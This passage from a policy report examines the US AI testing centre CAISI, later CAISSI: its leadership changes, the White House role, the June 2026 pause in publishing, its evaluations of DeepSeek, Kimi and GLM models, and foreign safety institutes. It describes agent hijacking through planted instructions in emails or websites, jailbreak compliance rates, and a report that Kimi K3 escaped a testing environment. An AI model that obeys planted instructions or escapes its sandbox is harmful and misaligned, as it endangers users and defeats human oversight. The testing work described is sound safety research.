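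The institute's attitude to other countries changed most. In a US Department of Commerce release about its first leadership team, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, said that "working in lockstep with our allies" was fundamental to the job, and also mentioned civil society alongside business. Lutnick told CAISI to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and to help NIST secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Officials following both instructions might work with European testers on a measurement method while arguing against European rules. CAISI continued to cooperate with Britain, including on a joint test of Kimi K3.

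CAISI's new work on foreign models raises a question about its independence. It makes sense to test a Chinese model for backdoors before American hospitals or power companies use it. But Lutnick also asked CAISI to assess "the state of international AI competition" and to promote American technology. The Commerce Department therefore has an interest in CAISI finding that American models are better and safer. That doesn't make CAISI's findings wrong, and outsiders can rerun tests on open-weight models, but it is a reason to ask how CAISI chose the tests.

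Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The tests fit MacKenzie's description, but the reasons Lutnick gave for doing them fit Carvao's. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted the institute to survive, so it had good reason to stress continuity.

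### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House gave CAISI more to do in July 2025, when it published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The plan repeated several of Lutnick's tasks almost word for word. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, and to look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The plan also included work that Lutnick had not mentioned:

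- studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and publishing the results where appropriate;
- helping other federal agencies evaluate the AI systems they use;
- working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how models work inside, controlling them and protecting them from attack;
- helping the teams that respond to cyber incidents prepare for incidents involving AI;
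- helping the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems.

The DARPA programme brought control of AI back into CAISI's published work, though as research led by another agency. In its plan, the White House told CAISI to study political speech, but only in Chinese models, and told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks. British ministers, by contrast, had said five months earlier that AISI would not deal with freedom of speech.

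Under the plan, federal agencies, including CAISI, were to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, but only Congress can provide money.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the administration fired him. The Washington Post's sources said that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was then in a dispute, according to a Ukrainian news story that relays the Post's account, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026).

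Putting a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models carries a risk of bias, since Burns might have been too gentle with old colleagues or too hard on their competitors. A government can manage that risk by keeping a director out of decisions about a former employer, as it would with a judge. Excluding everyone from the leading companies would rule out much of the available expertise. AISI hired some of its research leaders from such companies and is stronger for it. The Post's sources gave the dispute, not a rule about conflicts of interest, as the reason. If they were right, a quarrel between the White House and one company decided who could run the office that tests the leading companies' models.

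Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was a science administrator. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, lists senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and at the Department of Energy, where Fall ran the Office of Science. Immediately before joining CAISI, he advised the deputy secretary of commerce.

During Fall's three months in charge, CAISI announced testing agreements with three more companies on 5 May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Then in June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays that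 report, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

Officials outside CAISI made some of the most important decisions about models in those weeks. President Trump's order of 2 June gave the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models need review. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon's contact for its safety concerns about Anthropic was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. It quotes a source calling Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who had been open about disliking Anthropic. Personal relations are a poor substitute for a testing process, though companies will use them if they work.

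The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned, and gave no public reason. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. That is possible, though it would mean the administration had put a temporary head in charge during the busiest period in CAISI's history. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Bennet reports that Raman had been assessing candidates for the permanent post for some weeks, and that officials expected to name someone in the coming weeks. They still had not named anyone when the Associated Press checked in November.

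An acting head can keep tests running, and Raman's double role ties the centre closely to the rest of NIST. But Raman also has to run NIST, whose work ranges from fire research to quantum science, and a temporary head is in a weak position to refuse a White House request or make multi-year commitments to companies.

### The Gold Eagle initiative

The White House launched a cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle the month Fall resigned. Сизов describes it as a clearing house for information about software vulnerabilities. Its participants included the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, but CNBC noted that the White House had not named CAISI among them.

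This omission alone is weak evidence that CAISI had lost standing, since its parent department was on the list and coordinating software repairs is a different job from testing AI models. But the jobs overlap, because frontier models can now find previously unknown flaws in software. A team that tests the models' cyber abilities will know early how many new flaws to expect and how easy they are to exploit. The executive order of 2 June had not named CAISI either. Two omissions in two months suggest that the White House didn't see CAISI as the obvious body to work on AI and cybersecurity.

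In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Сизов remarks that the government created CAISI for this mission. That is only partly true, because CAISI has no power to punish anyone, as FINRA can punish its members. Google DeepMind had signed a testing agreement with CAISI two months earlier, but Hassabis evidently thought that something else was needed.

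### From AI to super intelligence

President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September, the day of the accord with AI companies. It directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but doesn't change the wording of laws. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI.

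Despite its latest name, the centre does not work only on machines cleverer than people. The current legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which includes spam filters. Most researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean an intellect that goes well beyond human abilities. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A narrower definition could eventually affect which systems federal programmes cover.

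By the next day, NIST had retitled its main AI page "Super intelligence", although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". By 12 October, news agencies were calling the centre CAISSI. The new name puts "innovation" before "standards" instead of after it, but Reuters still described the centre's job as evaluating advanced models for safety and capabilities. The second renaming therefore looks much less important than the first, when Lutnick rewrote the centre's tasks.

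The name may change again. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in December that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. Obernolte's bill for the centre would give it a fourth name. Frequent renaming slightly harms a standards body, because companies and foreign governments need to know whose guidelines they are following and whether the office behind them will still exist in a few years.

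### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. The group is to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and the public, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group and also became the administration's "AI czar" that month.

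By early November, the White House had told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the Force, a new group to coordinate AI policy, and had asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. It did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The government had set up that office to test for AI risks, but it did not yet have a director.

### Who do the staff answer to?

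Formally, CAISSI's staff answer to Raman, who answers to Lutnick. Two news reports from autumn 2026 describe a different arrangement. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a 12 October story in The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect people still working there.

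These may be two descriptions of the same change. The administration had not announced either. The Information cited unnamed officials from the White House and the Commerce Department, and Reuters could not immediately reach either institution.

One of those officials, a senior figure at the Commerce Department, said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns left and Fall arrived. If so, the White House was helping to run CAISI well before anyone reported it, and Fall may never have been fully in charge.

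If CAISI's testers found a serious cyber ability in a model a week before its launch, they could take the finding to Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, or Clayton's group, and the public has no way of knowing who would decide what to do. An informal reporting line also leaves less of a record than a formal one, so Congress would find it harder to establish afterwards who gave an instruction.

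Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Events earlier in the year suggest that political pressure could also make findings harsher. If an administration is in a dispute with one developer and on good terms with another, its testers may feel pressure to be harsher on the first and more lenient on the second. They could do this without falsifying anything, for example by spending three weeks attacking one company's safeguards and three days on another's.

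Others see an opportunity for the centre, because a testing team that reports to the White House could get its results to the people who now make many of the important decisions about AI. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer. Greater prominence might also bring more money, though Congress would have to agree to any increase. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

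Events since April give the optimistic view only limited support. If Kratsios and Cairncross were helping to run the centre by then, their involvement did not get it a named role in the June order or in Gold Eagle. Trouble between the White House and the Commerce Department might explain that, and moving the staff might solve it, but such trouble would not explain why officials told the centre to stop publishing. The centre could also gain influence and come under more political control at the same time, because advisers who work beside the president can deliver a warning within the hour, and the president can then decide to withhold it from everyone else.

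## What did the US centre publish, and why did it stop?

Between September 2025 and autumn 2026, the US centre published at least six evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's output for that period includes no evaluation devoted to an American model. In June 2026 administration officials told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports. The pause was either short or partial, because CAISI published another evaluation on 17 July.

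### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first large public comparison covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's announcement of 30 September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compares them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

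CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them to measure performance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* lists the public ones, which include SWE-bench Verified (repairing real faults in software), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and three mathematics contests. CAISI built other tests itself, including one for political censorship, for which no standard test existed. NIST's main findings were:

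- The best American model outscored V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance.
- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.
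- When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The third finding concerns agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a website. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

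Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broad conclusion from all this: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

### Which comparisons are sound?

The gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to be chance, but it depends on how CAISI ran the models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through a service, where the developer can add filters around the model. The result is therefore a good guide for a business that wants to run DeepSeek on its own computers, and to what a criminal could do with the weights. It is a weaker guide to DeepSeek's app, which may have its own filters.

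The hijacking result is similarly limited because the announcement gives only the ratio. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know the actual rates.

Lutnick's claim about performance depends heavily on which American model one picks. CAISI published scores for most of the same models that December, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which is about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

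| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
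| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

"Trailing far behind" fairly describes V3.1's cyber results, but not the rest. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by about 30 points in the two cyber tests but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in both mathematics tests and, very slightly, on GPQA. For anyone who wants to run a model privately, the relevant comparison is between open-weight models, and there V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks.

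The cost finding is the least secure. The American model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). One cheaper model shows that DeepSeek wasn't the best value, but not that American models are cheaper in general. The result also didn't hold when CAISI repeated the exercise in spring 2026. DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more.

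In the critical essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Hartford objects that CAISI found no evidence of malicious behaviour by the models themselves. That is a fair reading of the announcement, since the hijacked agents stole passwords because CAISI's simulated attackers told them to. Hartford also says CAISI should have tested older American models, which would have helped show whether DeepSeek was unusually careless or just at an earlier stage of development. But in saying that DeepSeek did "slightly worse on certain benchmarks", Hartford plays down the cyber gap about as much as Lutnick played up the others.

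### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's later reports are more restrained. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. CAISI also measured how often the model agreed with Communist Party talking points, and found that it did so about 26% of the time when tested in Chinese and 7% in English.

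NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May, puts that model about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied two. CAISI got its estimate with a method adapted from school examinations, called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

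CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together and puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

This method treats ability as a single quantity, which is a strong assumption here. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and different weights would have given a different lag. However, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick those that made DeepSeek look bad.

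According to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model. It also withstood CAISI's automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. Not all Chinese models, therefore, had the weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's agents in 2025.

GLM-5.2's protection against misuse was patchier. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attack code. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI added that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

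CAISI and Britain's AISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights. The two institutes said Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests to a few cyber tasks. One was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

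In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI and AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. A sixth evaluation covered Z.ai's GLM-5.3 after that model's release in August.

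### Chinese models in public, American models in confidence

Consent explains much of this pattern. Anybody may test open weights and publish the results, whereas American companies let CAISI see unreleased products under agreements that promise no publication. But consent can't explain all of it, because the American models eventually go on sale too. AISI has published results on named American models, and so has CAISI. Its GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.5, which CAISI tested with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. CAISI can therefore publish results on American models, but it has used them as a comparison for Chinese ones.

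Some of what CAISI measured, such as price and downloads, concerns competition and has little to do with safety. NIST reported a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek's models for 2025. Politicians also used the report immediately. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, told Axios that it should win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

The security tests would be worth doing under any trade policy, because a hospital, for example, that builds an agent on an open-weight model needs to know how easily a stranger could take control of it by email. On balance, the measurements serve safety, but the choice of which developers to report on also served trade policy, as did Lutnick's commentary in 2025. CAISI deserves credit for publishing that V4 Pro was good value and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, since neither finding helped to sell American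 models.

### The pause of June 2026

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, first reported the halt on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed his order on frontier models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue testing internally and sharing its results with other agencies.

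According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There was also a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal counted the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both motives may have played a part, and a classified process would have suited either. The only official reply came from Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, who told the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda. She neither confirmed the pause nor explained it.

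No government official has said which reports CAISI held back. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but published only a handful, so most of its findings were unpublished even before anyone ordered a pause.

The publication dates hardly show a pause. CAISI published its second report on Chinese models 10 weeks after the first, its third 20 weeks after that, and its fourth, on GLM-5.2, another 11 weeks later. It finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at most 38 days for reports on Chinese models, if it applied to them at all. It could have lasted much longer for American models without any visible effect, because CAISI was not publishing reports on those.

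### Questions from Congress

The first public objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who wrote on 30 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd did not address the letter to Lutnick, who is formally in charge of the centre. That choice fits a report in The Information, relayed by Reuters in October, that the two White House officials had been helping to manage the centre since spring.

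Senator Ted Budd's case for resuming publication rested mainly on American competitiveness. He argued that open findings help the whole American research community, and that the DeepSeek report helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the National Security Agency's new role and asked only that CAISI work alongside it. The GLM-5.2 report appeared 17 days after his letter, but there is no evidence that the letter caused this.

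In August Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) says he asked about CAISI's lack of a permanent director and why it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News later said Congress had asked in August why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. If that refers to Khanna's letter, his question was narrower.

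Khanna was right that these findings had disappeared. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship. The V4 Pro evaluation, published a month before the reported pause, doesn't have one either, so the June instruction can't be the whole explanation. The AI Action Plan had specifically asked for this research.

Khanna (2026) also pointed out in the letter that Kimi K3, whose weak safeguards CAISI and AISI had described in July, escaped from a testing environment in August.

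### Can a test report help an attacker?

There are good reasons for secrecy. If CAISI announced that a jailbreak worked on a product with millions of users, attackers might exploit it before the company fixed it. Someone planning to poison people might use a detailed account of what a model can do in biology to choose a model and decide what to ask it. Reports could also reveal which attacks the intelligence agencies consider plausible.

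These are good reasons to delay a report or cut parts of it, but weaker reasons to publish nothing, because a table of scores contains no instructions. Keeping scores secret also achieves little when others publish them. In July 2026, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, so attackers could learn from a British government website which models were strong. The case for secrecy is weaker still for open-weight models, because attackers can download and test them.

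The clearest loss from secrecy is a check on companies' claims about their own products. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on. A company choosing a model could use that result. CAISI and AISI also separately found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and readers could see that they agreed only because both institutes had published. Buyers of American models get no comparable check on developers' claims from the US centre, and governments without their own testing laboratories have to rely on what others publish.

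The classified tests that President Trump ordered in June won't fill that gap. Senator Ted Budd's office notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. If the tests are poor, people outside government may never find out. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, doubts that all the agencies in charge are fit for the work. One of the three, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials.

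### What NIST still makes public

The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Besides the evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, NIST's list includes two documents that outside evaluators can use, both issued under the name CAISSI, which the centre took only that autumn. One sets out practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The other is draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

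NIST also has a newer public programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026) reported on 27 July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. NIST says the Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the platform, which it describes as a "sequestered testbed" for researchers. Developers can't train on the test data, so the programme could become a good source of trustworthy scores. But it is voluntary and starts with image analysis, so it won't measure whether a new American model can break into a network or help somebody make a weapon.

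## How do other countries' institutes differ, and what does their network do?

Britain and the United States each built a new testing team inside government. Most of the countries that followed gave the work to existing organisations, and most kept the word "safety" after the British and American governments dropped it in 2025. Nine countries and the European Union, but not India or China, belong to an international network that compares ways of testing AI.

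| Country | Start | Host | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a public technology agency | Test methods, guides and standards |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Research and test methods |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation department | Funding and directing safety research |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | Testing, research and policy support |
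| France | January 2025 | No separate organisation; two government offices steer it | Coordinating existing agencies |
| India | January 2025 | IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Projects at partner institutions |
| China | February 2025 | No single host; an association of existing institutions | Representing Chinese AI safety work abroad |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | Testing models and advising regulators |

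### Japan's institute inside a public agency

Japan's institute involves twelve ministries and agencies, including the Ministry of Defense, and five research and technology organisations, according to Japan AISI (2026). Its secretariat works inside one of the five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Akiko Murakami, the executive director, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. That job is less of a conflict of interest than one at an AI developer would be, because an insurer uses AI but doesn't build frontier models.

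Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) includes fairness, privacy and transparency in AI safety, along with security. Japan has therefore kept a subject that British ministers removed from the work of Britain's AISI. Much of the Japanese institute's work helps companies test their own products. In September 2025 it released an open-source tool that turns its written guides into tests a company can run, and about ten companies then joined a task force to improve it. Other groups work on robotics and healthcare. This help could be useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it is different from checking a new frontier model before release.

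Japan AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and acknowledges that this design has drawbacks. Its partners have different rules for handling information, its several layers of governance make quick decisions difficult, and civil service conditions make it harder to hire AI specialists. It lists developing the ability to evaluate AI in-house as a future task. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic, which it describes as cooperation towards a trusted AI ecosystem. This is much vaguer than a promise of pre-deployment testing.

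Japan's government wants its AI safety institute to do more, and a draft plan in December 2025 proposed doubling the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that ministers revised the plan only about six months later because of advances in AI, with models such as Claude Mythos and the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks in mind.

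Under the new plan, the institute is to evaluate highly capable frontier models proactively to deter threats to national security, and to collect information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) also wants it to continue writing guidelines and helping with international standards. The plan brings Japan closer to British and American priorities, but the institute keeps its name and adds the new work to a broad remit, whereas Britain narrowed its institute's remit. The Cabinet Office describes Japanese AI policy as encouraging voluntary steps by businesses, so the institute will probably still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

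### Singapore, South Korea and Canada

Singapore's government chose the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. It has had a lot of influence on how other institutes test, because it has led joint exercises and runs them on Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing software. It still used the name AI Safety Institute in July 2026, when it published a paper on testing whole AI systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Singapore institute's advice: identify the relevant risks, build a realistic environment, and measure how the system reached a result as well as the result itself. Testing the whole system matters because a bank's assistant, for example, might leak a customer's details from a database it can search, even if the model inside it does well on every standard test.

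South Korea put its institute in ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the science minister to run an AI safety institute. This gives the Korean institute a basis in law, which neither AISI nor the US centre has, but the protection is limited because the act doesn't require the minister to run one. The act also requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing to assess and reduce the risks. The ministry enforces this duty, so the institute's researchers don't have to police the companies they work with.

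*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a Korean experiment on whether AI agents' safety depends on the model's size and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Temperature made no significant difference to safety in the model the researchers tested. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception on fraud tasks. The researchers couldn't establish why, but suggested that the AI model grading the answers might have made mistakes.

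Canada's government set up the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute mainly for research. Its initials, CAISI, are the same as those the US centre used until autumn 2026. The research organisation CIFAR funds academics to work on questions they choose, while the National Research Council's scientists work on government priorities. In July 2026, still under its original name, the institute published a case for "maximum transparency" about evaluations. It said testers should state their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about weapons and details of successful jailbreaks.

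A university or research institute is a good place to develop tests because researchers can publish and move between problems, but it seems less suited to holding a company's unreleased model or classified information about weapons. That may not matter much to a government whose institute works mostly with open-weight models, though it would if the institute took on the kind of national security work that Japan now plans.

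### France, India and China

France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer the work. Using existing organisations gives France access to specialists without staffing a new laboratory, but those specialists have to divide their time between INESIA and their agencies' other duties.

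France announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and *sécurité*, two weeks before Britain renamed AISI. *Sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so the name is poor evidence that France preferred one to the other. INESIA kept the name in 2026 and published a paper in July on what to test when money, time and access are short. The paper advises evaluators to first identify which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those find something.

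India's IT ministry designed its AI Safety Institute as a hub that works through universities and other partner institutions. The institute's projects have included detecting deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) and reducing bias. Indians already face these harms, and studying them doesn't require confidential access to an American company's unreleased model. The international network met at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026, but the network's published membership in July 2026 didn't include India.

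The China AI Safety and Development Association differs from the other institutes in its purpose, which is to bring together existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Its members also do their own technical work. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. China, like India, was still outside the network in July 2026.

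The association doesn't decide which Chinese models may go on sale. Chinese regulators have power over releases because rules from 2023 require a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These assessments focus heavily on political content, so they don't replace the weapons and cyber tests that AISI runs. But comparing only the bodies called "institutes" would wrongly suggest that China has no compulsory checks.

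### Australia's late start

Australia signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but announced its own AI Safety Institute only in November 2025, to launch in early 2026. Until then the government took part in international work through other bodies. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, for a joint test of models in several languages, according to its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australian testers also reran the Mandarin part themselves to see whether a different computing environment changed the results.

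Australia put "safety" in its institute's name nine months after Britain dropped the word from its own. Japan, Singapore and Canada also still used it in July 2026, and South Korea wrote it into law. Britain and the United States are therefore exceptions among the national institutes, at least in name. An institute's name doesn't fully describe its work, however, since the change in Japan's duties shows that a safety institute can also take on national security testing.

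### The network of 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The US AI Safety Institute became the first chair, according to NIST's launch announcement. The EU's office is part of the European Commission, which has legal powers over developers.

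The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting results, and helping countries in every region take part. Members planned to develop common practices, run joint tests, and share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate", which left each government free to withhold its findings.

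At the launch, members also agreed that AI risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, involve many kinds of people, and be repeated as systems change. Their first research agenda dealt with synthetic content, such as sexual images made with AI and recordings used for impersonation and fraud. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for this research. The network therefore began with a broad idea of safety, although its largest members were already concentrating on hacking and weapons.

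### Three scores for one model

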